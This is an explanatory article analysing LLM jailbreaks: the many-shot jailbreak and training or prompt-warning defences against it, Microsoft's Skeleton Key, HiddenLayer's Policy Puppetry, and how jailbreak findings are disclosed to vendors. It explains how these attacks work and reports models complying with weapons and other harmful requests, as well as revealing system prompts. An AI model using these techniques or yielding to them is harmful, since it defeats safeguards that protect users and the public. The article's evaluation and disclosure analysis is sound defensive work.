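|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

If the intercept doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. With the lower slope, 1,024 examples work only as well as four did before the repair, and reaching 37% would take about a billion.

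Real measurements are harder to interpret than these. A harmful answer to a question about, say, fraud may run to several paragraphs, and $P$ is the probability of that exact text, so the measured resistance of Claude 2.0 on the harmful questions was in the hundreds, even with many examples. A fall in resistance shows that the model is moving toward compliance, but it does not give the share of requests that the model will answer. Resistance is much more closely related to that share for the yes/no questions, where the whole answer is a single word.

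The formula also fits poorly when there are few examples. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose replacing $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another constant. Resistance then stays nearly level until the number of examples approaches $n_c$, and falls as a power law after that.

### Why the weakness is hard to separate from the ability

On six harmless benchmarks, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, Claude 2.0's base model also answered better as it saw more examples, and a power law again described the improvement well. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, a vendor that weakens one may also weaken the other.

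The researchers also worked out why a power law might arise at all, using a much simplified model. One component of the network reads all the examples and passes on a weighted average of what it finds:

$$h_n = \frac{c\,v_0 + v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n + c}.$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the contributions of the examples, and $v_0$, with weight $c$, is a leftover unrelated to them. Each example contributes the pattern common to all of them, plus some noise of its own. As $n$ grows, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which produces a power law with a slope of one half. If the examples are all identical, there is no noise, so only the leftover fades, in proportion to $1/n$, and the slope is one. The researchers left it to later work to find out whether real models behave this way.

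Model size seems to matter as well. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer examples, which the researchers attribute to a steeper slope. This fits the pattern described earlier for unusual text formats, where only models able enough to read the format were vulnerable to it. However, the paper's appendix makes the slope explanation less certain than the size effect itself. For an older family of models, a formula with the same slope at every size fitted two harmless benchmarks well, though it did not fit the personality questions.

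### What further training did

Vendors usually respond to a jailbreak by training the model against it. Anil and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and tracked the intercept and the slope during each.

They began with the ordinary training that makes a model helpful and harmless. Both of its usual stages, learning from example answers and learning from rewards, raised the intercept. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a plain request. But the slope did not get any flatter, so each additional example wore down the model's resistance as fast as before. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the text describes a rise.)

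Next, the researchers trained models on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, each prompt paired with a harmless answer, and tested them on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the slope hardly changed. Rewarding harmless answers to many-shot prompts had the same effect on a smaller model. Making these prompts a larger share of the training, up to half, made no difference. The constant $K$ also changed little.

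Since the slope stayed the same, this training only delayed the jailbreak. For any amount of it, a longer prompt would restore the attacker's chances. To bring resistance down to a level $R$ when $K$ is zero, an attacker needs

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples, so multiplying the intercept by $m$ multiplies the number of examples by $m^{1/\alpha}$. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the intercept quadruples the number. With a slope of 0.1, it multiplies the number by 1,024. A vendor whose model has a shallow slope and a fixed limit on prompt length could get real protection this way, and the researchers accept that a higher intercept might be enough for such a model.

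They questioned whether the higher intercept would last, because other jailbreaks can lower it again. Lowering it helps an attacker through the same arithmetic that makes raising it so valuable to the defender. When they combined many-shot jailbreaking with an unrelated jailbreak from *Jailbroken*, the probability of a harmful answer rose at every prompt length.

### Adding warnings to the prompt

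A vendor could prevent the attack completely by accepting only short prompts, but customers would lose the benefit of long ones. Anthropic had more success with methods that check or change a prompt before the model sees it. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%.

Anthropic's post describes these methods as classifying and modifying prompts. According to the paper, the 2% figure comes from modifying them. The researchers added a warning before and after the user's text, telling the model to beware of jailbreaks, and tested this on deception questions using a prompt with 205 examples. Another defence, which put examples of refusals before the prompt, lowered the rate only from 61% to 54%. Results on shorter prompts were similar.

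The fall from 61% to 2% is large, but it covers one category of request, and the paper's experiments are on Claude 2.0 unless it states otherwise. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warnings would impair the model's answers to ordinary users. If a vendor adds the warning only to prompts that a classifier flags, those it misses get no protection, and Anthropic acknowledged that variations of the attack might evade detection. Changing the format of the examples did not prevent the attack in the researchers' tests. It altered the intercept but left the slope much the same, so a filter that recognises one format can at best force an attacker to use another.

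This defence also requires the vendor to run the model. Two of the five models in the cross-vendor test, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are open models. When other people run them, Meta and Mistral AI do not receive the prompts and so cannot add a warning.

### Private notice, then publication

Before publishing, Anthropic confidentially shared the details with researchers in academia and at competing AI companies. Its post does not name the companies or give the date it told them. It also does not mention an embargo, so it is unclear whether this was full coordinated disclosure, with an agreed period for repairs, or only an early warning.

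Anthropic gave four reasons for making the finding public:

- The jailbreak was hard to fix, and more researchers working on it might find a solution sooner.
- Anthropic wanted AI companies and researchers to get into the habit of sharing such findings openly, and it had already told many of them about this one.
- The attack was simple, and researchers had already studied short versions of it. With so much attention on long prompts, somebody else would probably discover it soon, if they had not done so already.
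- Current models did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", in Anthropic's judgment, but future ones might. It was better to work on jailbreaks before that happened.

The likelihood of rediscovery seems the most persuasive of these. Papers from 2023 had described the version with a few examples, and anyone with access to a longer prompt could have tried adding more. The argument from limited harm applied to the models of 2024 and gets weaker as models improve. Anil and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweigh the risk that people will adopt the method, and add that few organisations were using AI in high-stakes fields such as defence or health care at the time.

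At publication, Anthropic was better placed than its competitors because it had already put some mitigations in place and was working on others. Its post does not include a reply from any competitor or report whether any of them had repaired its models. The paper identified models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI as vulnerable. Any vendor that had not received the private notice, or had not acted on it, now had a published weakness to deal with.

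### Whether later training flattened the slope

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful conclusion about training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). Panickssery had also worked on the original paper. The two combined further training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with input cleaning, in which the company running the model removes certain formatting markers from the user's text. They assumed that an attacker would know about the cleaning and work around it, and they included such attacks among the roughly 4,000 training examples.

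They then tested the model with 100 attacks on each of four sets of questions. Most attacks contained 48 examples, but those on the third set of harmful questions contained 28. The table gives the share of answers that an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified as inappropriate.

| Test questions | No defence | Input cleaning | Further training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
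| Harmful, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless, attack seeks insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The figures without a defence come from testing harmful questions on another vendor's model, a kind of test the 2024 paper lacked. With no examples in the prompt, the rate of inappropriate answers was 5% on set 1 and 1% on set 2, so the examples made a large difference. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months after Anthropic's publication, and the model still had the weakness.

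Further training almost eliminated the jailbreak, including on sets 2 and 3, which were not used in the training. Input cleaning alone worked well on the harmful questions but poorly on the insults. With GPT-4 Turbo as a second judge, the measured rate of insults after cleaning was 54% instead of 73%, but the general pattern was the same.

The more important claim is that, on three of the four sets, the trained model's resistance no longer fell as the number of examples increased. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to their training data, which included attacks designed to get around input cleaning. The 2024 researchers had not included such attacks, and Ackerman and Panickssery argue that without them a trained model does not generalise beyond the kinds of attack it has seen.

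Another possible explanation, which the 2025 study does not rule out, is that its model was never tested on an attack longer than those it had trained on. The training attacks contained up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the set, and the tests stopped at 48. The 2024 researchers trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. This is a serious gap in the 2025 study, because the original worry was about prompts longer than the vendor had prepared for.

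On harmful set 1, the trained model's resistance also kept falling, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would start working again at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length of the longest prompts in the study, but a small fraction of the million tokens that some commercial models accepted in 2024. As before, the training seems to have delayed the jailbreak for this set.

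Input cleaning may also have looked more effective because the tested model was small. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted some attacks because it could not understand them. A larger model might understand the same attacks and comply, in which case cleaning would protect it less and training would matter more.

The training did little damage to the model's other abilities. The trained model did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, which is evidence against the fear that fixing the jailbreak would ruin in-context learning. Its score on a standard conversation benchmark changed from 7.85 to 7.73, which is within the margin of error, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But when two AI judges compared long ordinary conversations, each preferred the untrained model's replies 53% of the time, and the trained model's 22% and 18%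 of the time, respectively. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style and expect more varied training data to reduce it.

The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal representations directly, but this either had no effect on the jailbreak or disrupted ordinary use as well. A different training method flattened the slope further, but they abandoned it because it might have been teaching the model the harmful behaviour.

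### The weakness in newer models

Anthropic did not eliminate the weakness from its own models straight away. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, published in late 2024, describes a method that relies on large numbers of tries. It reports that adding many-shot examples let this method reach the same success rate 28 times faster on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, more than two months after publishing the many-shot finding and describing its first repairs. The result shows that examples in the prompt still weakened the model's refusals, though not that many-shot jailbreaking worked on it by itself. The researchers told other leading labs about the Best-of-N method before publication, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

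Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both more than two years old, so results on them are a poor guide to the models on sale in October 2026. The underlying tendency has probably survived in some form, because in-context learning is still central to how people use these systems. But a safety classifier should be able to recognise a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples fairly easily, so products that run one are probably better protected against this attack than open models. Safety training is the only fix that comes with an open model when it is downloaded, and Ackerman and Panickssery point out that whoever downloads the model can undo that training.

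## Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry

Anthropic's many-shot paper measured one jailbreak closely on the company's own model but reported little about harmful requests on other companies' models. In the next two well-known disclosures, Microsoft and the security company HiddenLayer each announced that a single jailbreak had drawn forbidden content from models made by most of the large vendors, but published very little about how often it worked.

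Both attacks exploit weaknesses in how a model determines who may set its rules. In Skeleton Key, the model accepts a user's changes to its rules. In Policy Puppetry, it mistakes the user's text for a policy from the operator, the business that runs the service. Microsoft classes jailbreaks as "direct prompt injection attacks", and HiddenLayer calls Policy Puppetry a prompt injection technique, but Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry are both jailbreaks because the attacker is the user.

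| | Skeleton Key | Policy Puppetry |
|---|---|---|
| **Finder** | Microsoft | HiddenLayer |
| **Tests** | April to May 2024 | No dates given |
| **Publication** | Late June 2024 | 24 April 2025 |
| **Models on which it worked** | Meta Llama 3 70B Instruct; Google Gemini Pro; OpenAI GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o; Mistral Large; Anthropic Claude 3 Opus; Cohere Command R Plus | Alibaba Qwen 2.5 72B; Anthropic Claude 3.5 and 3.7; DeepSeek R1 and V3; Google Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5; Meta Llama 3 and 4; Microsoft Copilot; Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B; OpenAI GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
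| **Requests** | Explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex, violence | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; mass violence; disclosure of the operator's private instructions |
| **Claimed result** | Full compliance on all seven; partial resistance from an eighth model, GPT-4 | Success on every model listed, in some cases after minor adjustments |
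| **Notice to vendors** | Before publication | No mention of any |

### Seven models and one partial exception

Microsoft first mentioned Skeleton Key at its Build conference in May 2024, where Mark Russinovich briefly covered it in a talk under the name Master Key. Microsoft published a detailed post about a month later. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Finds Multiple AI Models Susceptible to 'Skeleton Key' Attacks*, published on 2 July, dates the post to the previous week.

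According to Microsoft, the seven models "complied fully and without censorship" on tasks from all eight categories. The jailbreak takes more than one message, but once it had worked, the user could ask for things directly. Microsoft contrasted this with earlier methods, which required indirect requests. If that held for every category on every model, Skeleton Key was universal in the researchers' sense as well as cross-vendor.

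Microsoft labels two of the seven models, those from Meta and Google, "base" and the other five "hosted", but defines neither term. A base model is normally one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, but the Llama model on the list had been. Microsoft may have meant a model without the filters that a hosting company adds. If so, the Llama and Gemini tests measured only refusal training, and the other five tests were harder because they also included whatever filters the host had switched on.

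GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak when it came in the user's message, but not when the request to change the model's rules came in the system message. Operators use this separate channel to give a model its standing instructions. Most applications built on GPT-4 don't let users write system messages, but anyone who uses the API can. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of the two channels was working.

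This is the most informative result in Microsoft's post because it compares two conditions on the same model and points to a reason for the difference. It also shows that models from the same vendor can differ. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024 as the successor to GPT-4, complied fully, so whatever protected GPT-4 was either missing or too weak in the newer model.

According to Microsoft, an attacker needs legitimate access to the model to use Skeleton Key, and a successful attack does not give access to another user's data or control of the system. It can get the model to do things it is capable of but would normally refuse to do.

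Microsoft also changed its own products. It set its Prompt Shields filter to detect the jailbreak on models it manages in Azure, its cloud service, and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. It added the jailbreak to its testing toolkit so that customers could try it on their own systems. Microsoft's list of seven contains none of its own products, so it is unknown how exposed Copilot was before the update.

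### One prompt, tried on everything

Conor McCauley, a lead researcher on the HiddenLayer project, told Forbes (*One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards*, 2025) that the team had a bypass that seemed very effective against GPT-4o. They were surprised to find that "the same prompt worked against practically all other models".

That order of events counts in HiddenLayer's favour. Trying a jailbreak written for one vendor's model unchanged on others is a fair test of transfer, because nobody has tuned it to the later targets. The result also fits a pattern, since hand-written jailbreaks transfer between vendors far better than machine-made ones. But not every model received the same text. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* mentions minor adjustments in some cases, and HiddenLayer's technical write-up marks 21 models as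 vulnerable, three of them with such adjustments. Forbes associates the adjustments with newer models and those trained for more advanced reasoning. An adjustment could be a trivial edit or the result of a long search for something that worked. Even without those three, 18 vulnerable models from rival companies would be a striking result.

HiddenLayer also describes the jailbreak as the first of its kind "post-instruction hierarchy". An instruction hierarchy is a ranking that developers train into a model so that the operator's instructions outrank the user's. Ten months earlier, Microsoft had credited much the same separation of operator and user instructions for GPT-4's resistance to Skeleton Key. If HiddenLayer is right, its jailbreak got past the defence that had limited the earlier one. This is plausible because text that a model takes for the operator's policy would get the operator's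 rank. But HiddenLayer listed successes rather than comparing success rates for models with and without the hierarchy, so its results can't show whether the hierarchy made the jailbreak harder to carry out.

The jailbreak could also get a model to reveal its system message, which operators often want to keep private. A model could be prone to this failure but not to giving weapons instructions, or the reverse. SecurityWeek quotes HiddenLayer as saying that such attacks are "extremely effective when handcrafted" to get around a particular system message. Successes with attacks tailored to one application do not support the claim that a single text works across vendors.

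HiddenLayer begins its summary by claiming that the jailbreak works on "nearly all" major frontier models. Further down, it writes that the jailbreak works "against any underlying model" and gives anyone with a keyboard "complete control over any model". The headlines in SecurityWeek and Forbes dropped the "nearly". HiddenLayer names no model that withstood the jailbreak, so it is unclear whether some did or whether the company had not tried them all. "Complete control" is also much more than a jailbreak gives an attacker, as Microsoft's list of limits shows.

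The list includes both Copilot, a finished product with Microsoft's own safeguards around it, and open models such as Mixtral and Llama, which people can run without outside safeguards. Success against Copilot is stronger evidence of a serious problem, especially since Microsoft had updated it against Skeleton Key the year before.

### What a list of successes can prove

One success shows that a model has a weakness, but not, in the words of Nguyen and colleagues, "how consistently an attack succeeds across requests and models", or how much effort that takes. Neither Microsoft nor HiddenLayer published an attack success rate, the number of tries, or a systematic comparison with the same requests sent without the jailbreak.

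The missing number of tries matters most for Policy Puppetry. Suppose that a jailbreak works only one time in ten on every model, and that a tester tries it up to 50 times on each of 21 models. The chance of at least one success on a given model is $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. The chance that all 21 models end up marked as vulnerable is

$$\left(1-0.9^{50}\right)^{21} \approx 90\%.$$

A full column of successes could therefore come from a jailbreak that fails nine times out of ten. With only one try per model, the same result would be strong evidence of reliability, because even a jailbreak that worked 90% of the time would have just an 11% chance of succeeding on all 21. HiddenLayer's researchers probably tried more than once on some models, as the adjustments suggest, and McCauley's account suggests that the jailbreak worked far more often than one time in ten. But the published results aren't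 enough to tell whether it was reliable.

Microsoft's claim is stronger on its face, because it covers every category as well as every model. Seven models and eight categories make at least 56 combinations. If the testers tried each combination once, a jailbreak that worked 95% of the time would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all of them, and one that worked 99% of the time a 57% chance. So either Skeleton Key was almost perfectly reliable in the spring of 2024, or the testers had several tries at some requests, or "all" in Microsoft's description is a little loose. (These sums treat each try as independent, which is a simplification.)

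Sending the same requests without the jailbreak, as a control, would show how much of the compliance was due to the jailbreak. Redmondmag's account of the one worked example that Microsoft published comes closest to this, but it covers only one request to one chatbot. The chatbot refused a plain request about making a petrol bomb, then complied after the jailbreak.

Testing without the jailbreak, as a control, matters more for some models than others. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak to three small open models. As scored by their AI judge, Llama 2 and Qwen3 answered none and Vicuna answered 12, or 24%. One of the jailbreaks in the study scored 44% on Vicuna, but the model might have answered more than half of those requests without it. Among larger commercial models, the poetry study found that Mistral AI's answered plain harmful requests far more often than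 Anthropic's did. Those models were newer than the ones Microsoft tested, but if the gap was similar in 2024, Claude 3 Opus is a much more impressive entry on Microsoft's list than Mistral Large.

How clearly an answer indicates a failure also varies by topic. A model that answers a bioweapons request has almost certainly failed in some way. Political requests are less clear, since many break no rule and models often answer them. Microsoft included both topics in its eight categories but gave no examples of the political requests.

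Neither company describes a scoring standard or a check by an outside expert, so it's also unclear what counted as compliance. Microsoft says the output appeared to be completely unfiltered and revealed the extent of a model's knowledge, but an unfiltered answer can still be wrong or useless. Readers therefore can't tell whether the weapons answers would have helped anyone.

Others have since been able to try both jailbreaks. An academic paper from October 2025 used Policy Puppetry as a baseline when comparing jailbreak methods, which is not the same as repeating HiddenLayer's tests on the original 21 models, some of which were already outdated by then. SecurityWeek, Forbes and Redmondmag described the companies' tests but reported none of their own, so their coverage does not independently confirm the results.

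Both jailbreaks very probably worked at least once on most of the models listed. It is not known how reliably they worked on any single vendor's models, or how the vendors rank in vulnerability.

### How the many-shot paper and a full benchmark compare

Anthropic's many-shot paper did better on each of these points, at least for its own model. It reported success rates for prompts of different lengths, and the shortest prompts, on which the attack failed, served as a kind of control. The researchers also checked their judge against human labels and directly measured the probability of a harmful answer, which does not depend on the number of attempts.

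Its weak point was that its cross-vendor test used only personality questions. Microsoft and HiddenLayer tried harmful requests on more vendors' models but did not measure how often those requests succeeded. None of the three disclosures is sufficient to show whether a jailbreak works across vendors.

A more complete test is possible, though expensive. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight open models from seven companies. It used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, sent both plainly and rewritten with twelve known jailbreaks. The researchers left one jailbreak out of the results because their automated judge could not handle it. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

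The increase depended heavily on the kind of request:

| Category | Plain request | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

These figures bear on Microsoft's categories. For weapons, nearly all the unsafe answers appeared only when the researchers used a jailbreak. For sexual content and hate, the models gave almost as many unsafe answers, or more, without a jailbreak. A report of full compliance on graphic sex or racism is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also sends the same request without the jailbreak.

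Three of the eight models, from Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues' possible explanations include real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten requests, and mistakes by the judge. Even the most effective category of jailbreak produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, far from the uniform success that Microsoft and HiddenLayer announced.

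That contrast does not refute either announcement, because Maple and colleagues tested much newer models, keep the identity of their jailbreaks secret, and include only single-message attacks, which rules out Skeleton Key. They report that they could not always reproduce the success rates in a jailbreak's original publication, even though they had looked for each jailbreak's best-performing version. They attribute this to the lack of a standard definition of success, to newer models, and to jailbreaks that their inventors had optimised for one model family. All three factors could also affect Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry, but neither has published success rates to compare against.

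Their scoring standard rates separately whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives the user practical help. For most categories, either one makes the answer a violation, so an unsafe answer is not always a useful one. When nine reviewers scored the same 40 answers, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.63 on whether an answer gave practical help. Since trained reviewers with a written standard disagree about practical help, a company's statement that a model complied fully doesn't establish how useful the model's answers were.

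Compared with human labels, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot have held throughout the benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, and the reported unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. The answers that people labelled were probably harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and this discrepancy supports the warning. Readers can see the problem because the researchers published the numbers, whereas Microsoft and HiddenLayer published nothing comparable to check.

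Researchers can publish such numbers without publishing the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts, code and configurations, and keep the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Microsoft or HiddenLayer could likewise have released rates, numbers of tries and controls without giving attackers more than the companies had already disclosed.

### What the companies were selling

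Both companies sell protection against the kind of jailbreak they disclosed. In its post, Microsoft recommended its Azure AI Content Safety filtering service and its Defender security product. HiddenLayer ended its summary by inviting readers to request a demonstration of its monitoring platform.

Microsoft and HiddenLayer both sell AI security products, which gives them a reason to describe a weakness as broad and serious, leave out the models that resisted, and favour remedies that a customer can buy. This incentive is not evidence that the tests failed or never happened. Anyone with access to the models could have checked either company's claim within hours, and the vendors listed had good reason to object if it was false. Microsoft also reported that the weakness affected Copilot and models it sells through Azure, and that GPT-4 resisted the attack in ordinary use, neither of which helped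 its sales pitch.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in publishing the many-shot finding, since it named rivals' models as vulnerable and described its own fixes. Unlike the other two disclosures, its paper includes the measurements, so readers can rely less on the company's word.

HiddenLayer's commercial interest is clearest in its argument that customers need external monitoring such as its own. The company reasons that the weakness is "rooted deep in the model's training data" and would be extremely difficult to fix. It says developers can either train the model further, which it compares to a game of whack-a-mole, or filter the training data, which it calls infeasible for similar problems.

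HiddenLayer's point about training has some support. Anthropic found that training delayed many-shot jailbreaking without stopping it, although later work on a small model had better results. The claim about training data has much less support. HiddenLayer gives no experiment that traces the weakness to data, and overlapping data is the least supported of the explanations for shared weaknesses. HiddenLayer's list of options also leaves out a classifier run by the vendor or hosting company, which Microsoft had already used against Skeleton Key. If external monitoring works, as HiddenLayer argues, a vendor's own classifier should work for much the same reasons, and its customers would not need to buy anything.

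The summary also describes possible harm in health care, finance, manufacturing and aviation, from exposed patient data to faulty aircraft maintenance. These scenarios are not based on any test or incident. They depend on what the AI system in each business can access and do, which is separate from whether its model will answer a forbidden request.

### What the vendors knew, and when

Microsoft says it shared its research with the affected vendors before publication, but does not say when. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, so OpenAI had at most about six weeks' notice about that model before the post appeared, unless Microsoft tested it before release. The technique's existence became public during that period, under another name, at the Build talk about a month before the full description. Microsoft describes its own fixes, but neither it nor Redmondmag quotes a reply from any of the six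 vendors or reports whether they changed their models.

It is unclear whether HiddenLayer told the eight vendors about Policy Puppetry before publishing it. Neither its summary nor its full write-up mentions advance notice, and SecurityWeek and Forbes quote no vendor. The company may still have contacted them privately, since its general disclosure policy commits it to some form of notice. Under that policy, HiddenLayer waits 60 days after the discovery or report of a vulnerability before publishing, although a later passage gives the period as 90 days. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using a severe vulnerability or if it expects severe harm, but it still commits to making reasonable efforts to reach the affected company first.

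HiddenLayer has not said when it discovered the jailbreak, so outsiders cannot tell whether the waiting period had ended for GPT-4o, the model on which the jailbreak first worked. The period had almost certainly not ended for GPT-4.1, which is also on the list. HiddenLayer's summary describes that model as newly announced, and OpenAI had announced it on 14 April 2025, ten days before HiddenLayer published.

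## How a finding reaches the other affected companies

On 25 April 2025, one day after HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry, the CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which describes two more jailbreaks that worked on most of the large vendors' chatbots. The center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Its advisory gives the date it notified each vendor. Anthropic, Microsoft and HiddenLayer left such dates out of their own announcements.

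Each vendor trains its own model, so a jailbreak that works on eight vendors' models needs eight repairs. In ordinary software, by contrast, a weakness that many companies share often comes from a component they all use, and its maintainer can fix it for everyone. The finder of a jailbreak, or someone acting for the finder, has to get the method to the right team at every company. Each team then has to reproduce the jailbreak, judge how serious it is and decide what to do. One vendor may finish its repair before another has read the report, and publishing the method at that point exposes the slower vendor.

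### Who can report, and on what terms

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) has the fullest comparison of reporting routes. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to vendors and want the system changed, so their account is informed but represents one side. Most of the terms below follow their August 2026 description.

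| Route | Who may use it | What it binds the finder to | Who learns of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Vendors, and researchers who know someone at a vendor | Only what the two sides agree | The companies that the finder chooses to tell |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The members' agreement | Other members |
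| CERT Coordination Center | Any finder | A limited embargo | The vendors that the center notifies, then the public |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researchers whom the company accepts | Confidentiality with no end date | That company |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Agreeing the time of publication with Anthropic | Anthropic, any other vendor the finder tells, later the public |
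| General safety address, or a report button in the product | Anyone | Nothing beyond the usual terms of use | That company, if somebody reads the report |
| Post on social media | Anyone | Nothing beyond the usual terms of use | Everyone at once, including attackers |

Whichever route a finding takes, each vendor decides whether and when to fix its model. Outside researchers also face some legal risk on every route, because trying to draw harmful answers out of a model violates vendors' usage policies. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who test their security in good faith, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks, which vendors often exclude from their security programmes.

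### The 2025 advisory

In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025), about a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. The April advisory applied the same process to several competing vendors. Dave Kuszmar had reported one of its two jailbreaks and Jacob Liddle the other. According to the CERT Coordination Center, Kuszmar's worked on eight vendors' chatbots, and Liddle's on the same ones except Meta's. Both worked with almost exactly the same text on every affected chatbot.

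| Vendor | Told on | Notice before publication | Reply on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| Google | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Statement of 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 days | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

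The center told companies on different dates but published the advisory on one day, so the vendors had very different amounts of time to make repairs. If each had needed 30 days, five would have finished well before publication, Meta would have finished about a week before, and Grok would have remained exposed for 13 days after. The center did not explain why it told X a month later than most of the others, or why there is no entry for Microsoft, whose Copilot is on the list of affected products. Microsoft may have heard through another channel.

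DeepSeek made the only statement on record. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said its model had hallucinated the internal details it appeared to reveal. It promised to keep improving the model's protection. The center accordingly recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, in an advisory that also names DeepSeek among the vendors whose chatbots are affected. Both entries can be right if DeepSeek and the center meant different things by a vulnerability. Security teams usually look for flaws in the system around a model, such as a way to reach another customer's data, while a jailbreak only changes what the model will write.

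The advisory is also inconsistent about repairs. The center wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its vendor-by-vendor record contains no statement from six of the seven companies and describes no change by any of them. Some vendors may have replied privately. The advisory outlines both jailbreak methods, but readers can't tell from it which of the eight chatbots were safe from them when it was published.

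The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but warned that their presence in so many systems raised the risk. This is a reasonable description, though a low rating gives a busy security team little reason to hurry.

Kuszmar kept looking for jailbreaks. The news site AInauten, summarising his article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that he found several weaknesses across nearly all the major models and called for slower deployment and more transparency. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), he found seven jailbreaks in total, two of which worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported those two, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". He says that when he later retried the one he had reported for the 2025 advisory, the same prompts still worked, and that Anthropic did not answer his emails.

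That complaint rests on Kuszmar's account, as reported by a Greek news site, and there may be an innocent explanation. A fix to one model does not necessarily carry over to its successor, and a model that usually refuses will still comply occasionally. The dispute would be easier to settle if vendors publicly defined "resolved," which could mean that they have blocked the method, blocked the particular text in the report, or only closed the report.

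### Notice between companies

A finding tends to reach more of the affected companies when a vendor discovers it. Anthropic told competitors about many-shot jailbreaking before publishing, and Microsoft told the vendors affected by Skeleton Key. Large companies employ people who know their counterparts at the others, and a company may take a report from another vendor more seriously than one from a stranger.

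The Frontier Model Forum has formalized this habit by brokering an agreement, described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, under which member firms share information about such weaknesses. The Best-of-N researchers used the Forum to warn other leading laboratories in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, nobody outside the Forum can tell how many warnings members share or how many lead to repairs.

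The agreement also has limits that more use would not remove. Vendors outside the Forum receive no findings through it, and an outside researcher can submit one only by persuading a member to pass it on. Members are also competitors, and each may hesitate to describe a weakness it has not yet fixed in its own model. Anthropic already had some fixes in place when it published the many-shot finding.

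A finding can also reach other companies privately through government testers. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had spent two years working on universal jailbreaks with most of the leading laboratories, including with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A team that works with several vendors can notice when the same jailbreak works on more than one vendor's models. Whether it may tell the other vendors depends on its agreement with each.

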